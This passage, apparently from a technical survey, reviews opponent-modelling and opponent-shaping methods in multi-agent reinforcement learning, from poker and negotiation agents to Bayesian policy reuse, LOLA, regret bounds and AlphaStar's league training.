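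Training had two phases. In the first, the agent played an equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict its opponents. In the second, it learned to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each training opponent. The weight of the equilibrium strategy was

$$\lambda=0.35\times\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\Big)$$

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. It was therefore 17.5% for an opponent with an exploitability of 0.2, and zero from 0.4 upwards.

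Caen and colleagues made 50 training opponents by shifting the equilibrium strategy towards habits such as calling too often. They then tested their agent, StratFormer, on twelve new opponents, covering six habits at two strengths each. StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. Most of this came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain would be 0.041. It lost 0.171 against an opponent who called slightly too often, apparently because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds.

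StratFormer lost only 0.05 against an equilibrium opponent, which Caen and colleagues take as a sign that it plays safely. But equilibrium opponents leave many mistakes unpunished, such as always folding in the earlier poker example.

None of these opponents changed strategy during a match. In later tests with opponents who did, *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) found that StratFormer needed 17 to 27 hands to recover.

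### Language models that simulate their opponents

A language model can read its opponent's past behaviour as text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, used this in repeated negotiations between two models. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 negotiate a price, and neither knows the other's limit. Before each message, the agent goes through three steps:

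1. It drafts five messages that follow different strategies.
2. A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. The two models continue the negotiation from each draft until it ends.
3. The agent sends the draft that led to the highest reward.

This is an approximate form of fictitious play, with the second model representing the opponent's average past behaviour. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also saw the full history and could adapt. But access to the history isn't enough on its own. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 negotiations without simulation, their results mostly did not improve.

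The table shows how many points each model gained over its normal play. In the columns marked "judged", a language model picked the best of the five drafts without simulating the rest of the negotiation.

| Agent's model | Buyer, judged | Buyer, simulated | Seller, judged | Seller, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | −1.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

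Simulation clearly helped buyers, but for sellers using Claude and Qwen3 its effect was well within the margin of error, so most of their improvement came from having several drafts to choose from. For Gemini, simulating four drafts also took about eleven times as many tokens as normal play.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much errors in the opponent model can distort the estimated value of a plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is off by at most the sum of the model's errors at the opponent's remaining turns. The error at each turn is the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any set of replies. With five turns left and an error of 0.02 at each, every plan's estimated value is accurate to within 0.1. The agent could overrate its chosen plan by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so its choice is worth at most 0.2 less than the best plan.

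Better results don't prove that a language model has an accurate picture of its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek against programs that form expectations about the other player. The researchers could read these expectations directly. In 54 recorded decisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true value. In a separate test, the model's estimates were less accurate than guessing the same value every time. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it from past moves.

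### When the predictor goes out of date

A predictor learns from recorded games, which can become stale like the data in any replay buffer. This happens most obviously when opponents develop strategies that the recorded games don't contain, but a change in the agent's own behaviour can also make the predictor unreliable.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of inference in a game where pursuers chase an evader whose level of reasoning is unknown. A level-0 evader follows a simple rule, and each higher level is a best response to a player one level below. The pursuers have a trained response to each level. At every step, a classifier estimates the evader's level from the game so far and selects the matching response.

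The first classifier learned from stored games in which the pursuers used one response throughout. In real play the pursuers switched responses based on its guesses, which led to situations that the stored games didn't cover. In theory, as with hidden cards in poker, how the pursuers choose their moves shouldn't affect what a given history reveals about the evader, but a network is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data. Training the classifier on-policy, on games that resulted from its own guesses, improved both its accuracy and the pursuers' results, even though the evaders' strategies never changed.

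A third method did better still. It used reinforcement learning to select whichever response earned the most, without guessing the evader's level. This can help because the response to the most likely opponent isn't always the best choice. Suppose the poker agent thinks it has a 55% chance of facing the frequent bluffer, against whom it should always call. From the payoffs given earlier, calling earns an average of 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.66 chips per hand, while folding earns 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.68. The agent should fold because a wrong call costs more than a wrong fold.

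The agent's estimate can also go out of date during a match. In the poker example, after 1,000 hands against the rare bluffer, the odds favor that type so heavily that if the opponent starts bluffing often, the agent needs about 1,100 more hands just to consider the two types equally likely. It can avoid this delay only by giving old hands less weight or detecting the switch.

### Exploiting a wrong inference

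An agent that acts on its inference also risks doing worse if the inference is wrong. In the poker example, always folding earns 0.23 chips per hand more than the equilibrium policy against the rare bluffer, but 0.67 less against an opponent who bluffs with every weak hand. If those are the only two possible opponents, the agent has to be right about three times in four to do as well as the equilibrium policy.

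According to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), existing methods fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small games with hidden information. An opponent can also deliberately mislead the agent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, simulated this in Leduc poker with an opponent that displayed an obvious weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it and then switched to the best response. An agent with no limit on its risk lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, while one that used their safety method lost 0.009.

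The method limits how exploitable the agent can become:

1. It compares how often the opponent takes each action with the equilibrium frequency, and ignores any difference that could be due to chance.
2. It builds a cautious opponent model that includes only the smallest deviations consistent with the data.
3. It computes a restricted response. This is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. A higher p exploits the model more but is riskier if the model is wrong.
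4. It calculates how much a worst-case opponent could win against the resulting strategy, and uses the strategy only if this is within a fixed budget.

The last step doesn't depend on the opponent model, so a wrong inference can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget, even if the opponent switches strategy. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play, in chips per hand, measured at the end of 800-hand matches against 24 opponents.

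| Agent's strategy | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.15 |

Restricted responses earned only slightly less profit than mixing in a full best response, and were far less exploitable. A full best response is an extreme strategy even when the opponent's mistakes are small. The full best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium had an exploitability of 3.01. Ataraxos had a similar problem when it searched without a penalty.

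The budget can also grow during a match. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm under which the agent risks only what it has already won from the opponent's mistakes. An agent that has gained 5 chips in this way could lose up to 5 on a wrong inference and still do as well as the equilibrium strategy.

Caution makes the agent slower. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around 1,000 observations of the same kind of situation to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. They tested their agent against twelve opponents with small, widespread deviations. It had acted on the deviations of only one opponent after 800 hands, and of seven after 5,000. The agent in the opening example needed only 35 hands because it assumed that its opponent was one of two known types. StratFormer is also faster because it was trained on a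 limited range of opponents, but it has no guarantee against opponents outside that range. Li and Huang's guarantee requires an exact calculation of the worst case, which is feasible in Leduc poker but not in full-size Texas hold'em or Stratego.

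## What if the opponent switches strategy or learns?

An agent that infers its opponent's strategy becomes more certain with every move, which makes it harder to adapt if the strategy changes. An opponent who switches among a few fixed strategies is easier to handle, because the agent can prepare a response to each. An opponent who learns may never play the same strategy twice, and its next strategy depends partly on what the agent does now.

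### Choosing from a library of responses

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, described a method for agents that have too little time to learn a new task from scratch. Their motivating examples included a museum display that adjusts to each visitor and drones that search for poachers. In a game, each opponent strategy takes the place of a task. Before the match, the agent trains a response to every strategy it knows about and records how well each response does against each strategy. During the match it repeats three steps:

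1. Choose a stored response, using the current belief, which gives a probability β(τ) to each known strategy τ.
2. Play that response and observe a signal, such as the score or the opponent's move.
3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}(\tau)\ \propto\ P(\text{signal}\mid\tau,\text{response})\ \beta_{\text{old}}(\tau)$$

Some responses reveal more about the opponent than others, so Rosman and colleagues use selection rules that leave room for exploration.

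In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent switches from playing rock 80% of the time to playing paper 80% of the time. Suppose the agent knows both strategies and starts with a 5% probability that the opponent is using the new one. Paper is eight times as likely under the new strategy (80% against 10%), so seeing paper once raises the odds of the new strategy from 5:95 to 40:95, or a probability of 30%. A second paper in a row raises it to 77%. The agent switches to scissors once this probability passes two thirds, the same threshold as for the share of new rounds in the replay buffer.

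Two papers in a row are therefore enough. A rock divides the odds by eight and a scissors leaves them unchanged, so the agent sometimes needs more rounds. On average, it takes just under three rounds and loses about 2 points, while the learner with the 10,000-round buffer took 6,667 rounds and lost about 4,700. As in the earlier poker example, the agent is this fast only because it knows both strategies in advance, including their exact probabilities.

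It also needs to start from 5%. With ordinary updating, a long run against the old strategy would have pushed the new strategy's probability far lower, causing the same kind of delay as in poker. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) extended the method to opponents who switch in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*. Their version, BPR+, keeps every probability above a small minimum.

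The minimum causes false alarms. At 5%, the agent would play scissors in about 1.6% of rounds while the opponent was still using the old strategy, losing an average of 0.02 points per round. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about 0.02% of rounds, but the agent would then have to see four more papers than rocks before it reacted to a real switch.

### Switches that the agent can't see

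Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 4 and the other earned 0. When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to always defecting, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds, while an earlier method took more than 30.

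The opposite switch, from always defecting to tit-for-tat, is much harder to notice. The best response to an opponent who always defects is to defect too, but a tit-for-tat player copies those defections and so looks the same as the old opponent. The agent keeps earning 1 point per round when it could be earning 3. BPR+ therefore keeps exploring after it has settled on a response, and explores more when its recent rewards are low. In 100-round games with this switch in the middle, exploration raised its average reward from 0.99 to 1.67, out of a possible 2. Against other switches, exploration lowered the average reward by at most 0.05 points per round.

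An agent that sees every move in rock-paper-scissors doesn't have this problem, but a poker agent that folds to every bet has a milder form of it. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents another method, DriftER, and proves that it detects switches with high probability.

### Strategies that aren't in the library

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent switches to playing scissors 80% of the time. The agent knows only the two earlier strategies, and scissors is equally likely under both, so its belief hardly changes. The agent may keep playing paper and lose an average of 0.7 points per round.

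BPR+ detects an unknown strategy by averaging the probability of the last few rewards under each known strategy. If every average is below a threshold, it starts learning a new strategy. In the example, the average is about 0.66 when the opponent is using a known strategy and 0.17 when it mostly plays scissors. With a window of ten rounds and a threshold of 0.4, fewer than 1% of windows from a known strategy would cause a false alarm.

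In one test, BPR+ faced an opponent who always defected, a strategy it had no model of. It needed about 60 rounds to detect the problem, explore and find the best response. When the same strategy returned later, BPR+ needed only about 3 rounds. These results depend on the opponent keeping the new strategy long enough for the agent to learn it.

*A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) adapted BPR+ to neural networks. It also addressed the problem that rewards can reveal little about the opponent's strategy. In a cooperative game where every failure to coordinate scores zero, the agent can infer from a zero that its guess was wrong, but not which of the other strategies is right. The paper's method, Deep BPR+, therefore trains a network to imitate the opponent's recent moves and compares it with stored models of the known strategies.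 It multiplies the belief in each strategy by a weight inversely proportional to the distance between that strategy's model and the new network, so a model a quarter as far away gets four times the weight.

Deep BPR+ uses DQN to learn responses to unfamiliar strategies. To save time, it starts from network layers already trained on all its earlier responses and adds a new output layer. In three small grid games, it identified strategies more accurately than BPR+, especially when the opponent switched often. Like BPR+, it assumes that the opponent won't switch while it is learning a new response. This makes DQN's task stationary, so the method avoids the problem of stale data but doesn't solve it.

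An opponent may also choose its strategy by modelling the agent. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) adds nested beliefs to policy reuse to handle this case. The agent estimates what the opponent expects it to do and uses that estimate to predict the opponent's move.

### When old games become useful again

If opponents return to earlier strategies, old games against those strategies again reflect how the opponents play. An ordinary replay buffer may have deleted those games by then, in which case the learner will have to relearn its response.

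*Opponent modeling with trajectory representation clustering* (Lv, Zheng and Hao, 2022) changed the rule for deleting games from the buffer. Its algorithm trains a network to summarise each game as a series of vectors and groups similar games into clusters, without being told which strategy the opponent used. When the buffer is full, the algorithm deletes the oldest game in the largest cluster 90% of the time and the oldest game overall the other 10%. Deleting the oldest game overall eventually removes old games that no longer help.

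They tested this in soccer on a 15×15 grid, with an off-policy method called soft actor-critic. The opponent had two styles of play and chose one at random for each game. Both were equally common for the first 100,000 steps, and then one dropped to 5% of games. The balanced buffer kept more games against the rare style, and the learner did better against that style than DRON or soft actor-critic with an ordinary buffer. In another test, a small increase in the share of such games helped a lot when they were very rare, but hardly at all when they were already common. The clusters didn't match the two styles closely, so the method doesn't seem to need accurate classification.

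A balanced buffer also misrepresents how often the learner will meet each opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner that can't tell its opponents apart stores equal numbers of rounds against the rock-lover and the paper-lover. It will always play paper, as in the earlier example of the alternating opponent. If 95% of its opponents are now paper-lovers, paper earns about 0.04 points per round and scissors would earn 0.63. Balancing works better if the learner can recognise its opponent during play, for instance from an embedding of the match so far. In the soccer game, the opponent's position gave the learner some information about which opponent it was facing.

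### Learning how to adapt

An opponent who is learning changes a little after every few games, and a library of fixed responses can't cover all its versions. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, instead trained agents to be good at adapting. This is called meta-learning. The agent looks for starting weights θ from which a few gradient steps, based on games against one version of the opponent, produce a policy that does well against the next version. With a single step, the adapted weights are

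$$\phi=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

where J_i is the expected return against version i and α is the step size. Training chooses θ and α to maximise J_{i+1}(φ), the return against version i + 1. If an opponent's changes follow a pattern, the agent can in principle learn to prepare for them.

During training, the agent plays fresh games with θ against version i and with φ against version i + 1. In a real match it meets each version only once, so it always plays with its adapted policy and keeps the results in a buffer of 75 games. It weights these games by how likely θ would have been to play the same way. The weights correct for changes in the agent's policy but not in the opponent's. With three games per version, the buffer covers 25 versions of the opponent, so some of the games are against outdated versions.

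Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested the method in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game for robots with several legs. The opponents were versions saved during a self-play run. Every three games, the agent faced a slightly better version that had trained on 90 more games than the last. In most cases, the meta-learners raised their win rates within about 100 games, while agents that relied on memory or continued to train with PPO often got worse.

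This advantage held only when the agents had little data. When they played more than 50 games against each version, agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to compete with the opponents, while the meta-learners did no better than before because they were limited to three gradient steps. Meta-learning also made training about ten times slower, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues doubt that it would work with sparse rewards. This is a serious limitation for card and board games, where the only reward often comes at the end.

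### Influencing what the opponent learns

The RoboSumo opponents in this test improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. A real learner also responds to the agent's play. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes between anticipating the opponent's next update, to prepare for the strategy it will produce, and shaping that update, by playing so that the opponent learns something that benefits the agent.

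Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method called LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ the weights of their policies. An ordinary policy gradient method improves V₁(θ₁,θ₂) as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA instead improves V₁(θ₁,θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step that the opponent will take next if it follows its own gradient with step size η. To a first approximation, LOLA's gradient is

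$$\nabla_1V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_2V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the opponent's policy would affect the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent can change the direction of the opponent's step.

Matching pennies shows what the second term does. Player 1 wins a point if two coins match and loses one if they don't. If the players choose heads with probabilities x and y, player 1's average result is (2x − 1)(2y − 1). The ordinary gradient for x is 2(2y − 1), and LOLA's is

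$$2(2y-1)-8\eta(2x-1)$$

Suppose x is 0.7 and y is 0.5. The ordinary gradient is zero because player 1's choice makes no difference against an even mix. But the opponent's next update will lower y to exploit player 1's bias towards heads. LOLA's second term therefore moves x back towards 0.5, which leaves the opponent less to exploit.

This works much like the magnet in MMD. If both players use step sizes of 0.1 and update at the same time, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 8% per update for two ordinary learners and shrinks by about 7% for two LOLA learners. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, LOLA agents also converged to equilibrium in repeated matching pennies.

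LOLA's best-known result is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, since defection earns more against any fixed choice by the other player. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which teaches the other player that defection earns less over repeated rounds.

LOLA makes strong assumptions about the opponent. The basic version has access to the opponent's weights, though *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA can use a model of the opponent instead, and can estimate gradients from games when it can't calculate them exactly. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false if the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they act as if they can shape their opponents without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

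### Cheaper ways to shape an opponent

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) avoids calculating the opponent's update. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action b in state s with a probability proportional to the exponential of Q₂(s,b), the action's value to the opponent. The agent can change these values by how it responds to each action. If cooperating and defecting are both worth 2 points to the opponent, it cooperates half the time. If the agent's retaliation lowers the value of defecting to 1, the opponent cooperates 73% of the time.

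LOQA adds this effect to an ordinary actor-critic update. Its agents trained for 2 hours on the Coin Game, a grid game in which each player can gain by taking the other's coins. A more elaborate version of LOLA needed 8 hours. The LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points when playing each other, close to the 0.35 that two fully cooperative players would get, and lost only 0.05 to an opponent who always defected. LOQA's "replay buffer" is an opponent pool, because it stores past agents instead of transitions. Without it, the agents cooperated less with each other and were easier to exploit.

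*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a still simpler method, which only changes the advantage that PPO uses. According to Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, the new advantage for agent i with a single opponent j is

$$A_t^{*}=A_t^{i}+\beta\gamma\,G_t\,A_t^{j},\qquad G_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{i}$$

where β sets the strength of the shaping and G_t measures whether earlier moves turned out better or worse for the agent than it expected. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action would cost the agent 0.5 points and gain the opponent 1. If G_t is 2, the new advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent learns to do this favour more often. If G_t is −2, the new advantage is −1.5. The agent thus learns to return both favours and injuries, as in tit-for-tat.

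Duque and colleagues used this method in a simulation of investment under climate risk, after increasing the effect of spending on climate protection so that companies faced a conflict between private and shared interests. The method produced more total wealth than PPO.

The methods for opponents who learn differ in what they need to know and which games they use.

| Method | Needed information about the opponent | Games used |
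|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | A series of its versions to train against | Fresh games in training; a small weighted buffer during a match |
| LOLA | Its rewards, its learning rule, and its weights or a model of its policy | Fresh games between the current policies |
| LOQA | Its rewards, and its action values or an estimate of them | Fresh games, including some against stored past agents |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, to estimate its advantages | Fresh games, as in PPO |

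The shaping methods need fresh games for the same reason as other policy gradient methods.

Researchers have tested shaping mainly in games where both players can gain by cooperating, so there is little evidence that it helps in the card and board games described earlier. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's advantage is the negative of the agent's, so Advantage Alignment only multiplies the agent's own advantage by 1 − βγG_t. LOLA's result in matching pennies is more encouraging, but each player in that game has only two moves to choose from.

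### What can theory guarantee?

None of these methods guarantees good results against an arbitrary opponent who keeps changing. Such guarantees usually concern regret, the total amount a learner loses relative to some benchmark over K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average regret per episode approaches zero.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, study a learner that sees the state and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. They prove that its regret grows no faster than

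$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}$$

apart from factors that depend on the size of the game and logarithms of K. L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. C measures how far the opponent's policies stray from a single fixed mix. It is zero for a fixed opponent and grows at most in proportion to K.

The bound is therefore √K for a fixed opponent and rises to K^(2/3) as the opponent changes more. Over a million episodes, the bound ranges from 1,000 to 10,000. If the opponent switches eight times, it is √(9K), or 3,000, however different the opponent's policies are. The learner doesn't need C or L in advance. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward it should get and starts learning again when its actual rewards fall too far short, which is another form of switch detection.

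How much this guarantees depends on the benchmark. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent spends half its rounds as a rock-lover and half as a paper-lover. The table shows what a learner would earn per round if it exactly matched each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Best response to whichever strategy the opponent is using | 0.70 |
| Best single policy for all rounds | 0.35 |
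| Best guaranteed result against both strategies (used by Liu and colleagues) | 0.23 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' benchmark is the most a learner could guarantee if the opponent chose whichever of these two strategies was worse for the learner. It is higher than the equilibrium value but lower than the 0.35 that the learner with the 10,000-round buffer earned by always playing paper. They can't use the second benchmark because earlier work showed that regret against it can grow exponentially with the length of an episode when the opponent's actions are hidden.

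The proof also assumes that the game has a finite number of states, that both players see the current state, and that the opponent changes policy only between episodes. The learner stores its estimates in a table, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In a game with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 moves per episode, the bound for a fixed opponent is larger than the most the learner could lose until about 10 million episodes, even without the constants and logarithms. The best known lower bound is √K, so whether K^(2/3) is the best possible rate is still an open question.

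Ordinary regret also doesn't account for how opponents respond to the learner. It compares the learner's results with what another policy would have earned against the same opponent moves, even though a different policy would have provoked different moves. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give the example of a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection pays 0.2 and mutual cooperation pays 0.6. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting. Tit-for-tat would earn them three times as much, but it has high ordinary regret because defecting would have paid even more if the opponent had still cooperated.

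Their alternative, repeated policy regret, accounts for how the opponent would respond to the policy used for comparison. No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might punish a single early defection forever, so a learner that defected once while exploring could never recover. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore limit how strongly players can react to the distant past, and one of their three algorithms also requires opponents to change slowly. Their results apply to repeated games with one simultaneous move per round, which are much simpler than poker or Stratego.

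## What do agents for real-time strategy games use?

In a real-time strategy game, two sides gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's base, without taking turns. The strongest agents for these games learn with policy gradient methods, often from games played by slightly older copies of their networks. They train against current and past copies of themselves, and sometimes also against agents that specialise in finding their weaknesses. During a match against people, they do not train further and respond using only what they see and remember.

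### What these games add

Fog of war hides everything except the area around a player's own units. A player can use a unit to scout the enemy's base, whereas a poker player has no way to look at a hidden card. Both sides also act at the same time, so even a player who saw the whole map would have to guess the opponent's next action.

Matches in real-time strategy games are long, and an agent has a huge number of choices at each decision. The table gives rough figures from the teams that built agents for three of these games.

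| Game | Decisions per match | Choices per decision |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Thousands | About 10²⁶ |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 for each character |
| Generals.io | About 730 | Up to about 4,800, including illegal moves |

Many strategies are viable, and they can counter each other as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who focuses on the economy may lose to an early attack, an early attack may fail against a solid defence, and a player who defends may fall behind one who focuses on the economy.

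### Why training is rarely purely on-policy

A purely on-policy learner has to wait for new games before each update, which is impractical if games are long. A game of Dota 2 can take up to two hours to simulate. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that waiting for complete games from the latest network would therefore allow only one update every two hours.

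Large systems play games and train the network at the same time. Many machines, called actors, play with copies of the network and send the game data to a central learner. The actors regularly fetch a new copy, but the learner keeps updating the network in the meantime, so the data come from a policy a few updates behind the learner's. This policy lag makes the data slightly off-policy.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced a correction for policy lag called V-trace. Suppose an actor with policy π_β played n steps from state s_t. V-trace trains the critic's estimate V(s_t) towards

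$$v_t=V(s_t)+\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1}c_i\Big)\,\rho_k\,\big[r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big]$$

where

$$\rho_k=\min\Big(\bar\rho,\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_\beta(a_k\mid s_k)}\Big),\qquad c_i=\min\Big(\bar c,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big)$$

The term in square brackets is the critic's error at step k. V-trace adds up these errors and gives less weight to those that follow actions the current policy would rarely take. If the actor's copy of the policy is up to date and the caps are at least 1, every weight is 1, and the target is the rewards from the n steps plus the critic's estimate for the state after them.

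The cap on ρ determines which policy the critic evaluates. Suppose the actor's old copy of the policy attacked half the time in some state and the current policy attacks 90% of the time. With a cap of 1, the critic learns the value of a policy between the two, which attacks with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The cap on c limits the noise from multiplying many weights and affects how fast the critic learns, but not what it converges to. The actor-critic method also multiplies each policy update by ρ.

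Espeholt and colleagues tested V-trace on five tasks in a simulated 3D world. They also tried drawing half of each batch from a replay buffer, which made the data more off-policy. Replay improved the final score on all five tasks with V-trace and lowered it on all five without any correction. In a game of laser tag against scripted players, for instance, replay raised the score from 31.3 to 34.5 with V-trace and lowered it from 5.0 to 2.8 without correction.

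The laser tag opponents never learned, so data from old games still reflected how they played. V-trace can't correct for a change in an opponent's strategy, because it computes its importance weights only from the learner's own action probabilities.

### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar was the first agent to reach the highest league of human players in StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

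The imitation data came from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. After training on this data alone, the agent ranked above 84% of human players. An earlier version, also trained only by imitation, won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" program, according to DeepMind (2019).

AlphaStar's reinforcement learning also used human games. Training penalized AlphaStar for moving away from the imitation policy, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order from a human game. The table shows how much each use of human data contributed, on a rating scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

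| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human build orders | 1540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "Very Easy" program, which was rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to use ground units would have to carry out thousands of precise steps by chance to discover a good strategy with air units. Any half-finished attempt makes its results worse.

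The starting point made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning without the penalty added only 84 points to imitation alone, and the penalty added another 380. The penalty works much like the magnet in MMD, but it pulls the policy towards human play. This may suit StarCraft better than a uniform magnet, which would pull the policy towards an enormous number of pointless actions.

AlphaStar's learner was off-policy. For each agent in training, 16,000 games ran at the same time, and the actors fetched new weights every 10 seconds. The learner kept the incoming data in a buffer and used them twice.

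V-trace alone worked poorly with StarCraft's many possible actions. Two different orders can have the same effect, so one of V-trace's weights may shrink even though the agent's play has hardly changed. The weights also multiply, so if each is 0.9, an error 50 steps later counts for only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used V-trace to update the policy but trained the critic without correcting for policy lag.

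They also added an update called UPGO. It follows the recorded game for as long as the agent's next moves seem at least as good as average. At the first worse move, it replaces the rest of the game with the critic's estimate. In the earlier chess example, where a policy plays a perfect opening and then blunders, UPGO would credit the opening moves for the good position they led to.

In a comparison of these methods, agents trained against ten fixed opponents had an average win rate of 49% with V-trace alone, 73% with the uncorrected critic and 82% with UPGO added. The opponents never changed, so these differences reflect how well each method used the agent's own slightly old data.

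The critic also received the opponent's observations during training. Without them, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. This effect is much larger than the one Lyu and colleagues found for centralised critics in most of their cooperative tasks.

### The league

AlphaStar used a league to deal with opponents that change. The league consisted of twelve agents in training and a growing collection of saved copies, called players. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

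| Agents in training | Opponents | Restart from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or older copies of them if the exploiter rarely wins | Each time they save a copy |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | A 25% chance each time they save a copy |

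Main agents choose their past opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which favours players that still beat them. A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents and doesn't need to play well against anyone else. When it finds one, a saved copy of it joins the league, and the main agents have to learn to beat that copy. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

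This arrangement also limits stale data. A main agent plays up to 65% of its games against frozen copies, so recordings of those games still show exactly how the opponent plays. It plays the rest against main agents that are still learning, but the learner uses each recording only twice, which leaves those opponents little time to change.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in smaller experiments with one map, one of the game's three races and no exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

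| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play against the latest version were almost as strong as those trained against the mixture but forgot much more, as in the drone experiment by Tang and colleagues. Training only against past versions avoided forgetting but produced much weaker agents. Training against the mixture produced the strongest agents and also avoided forgetting.

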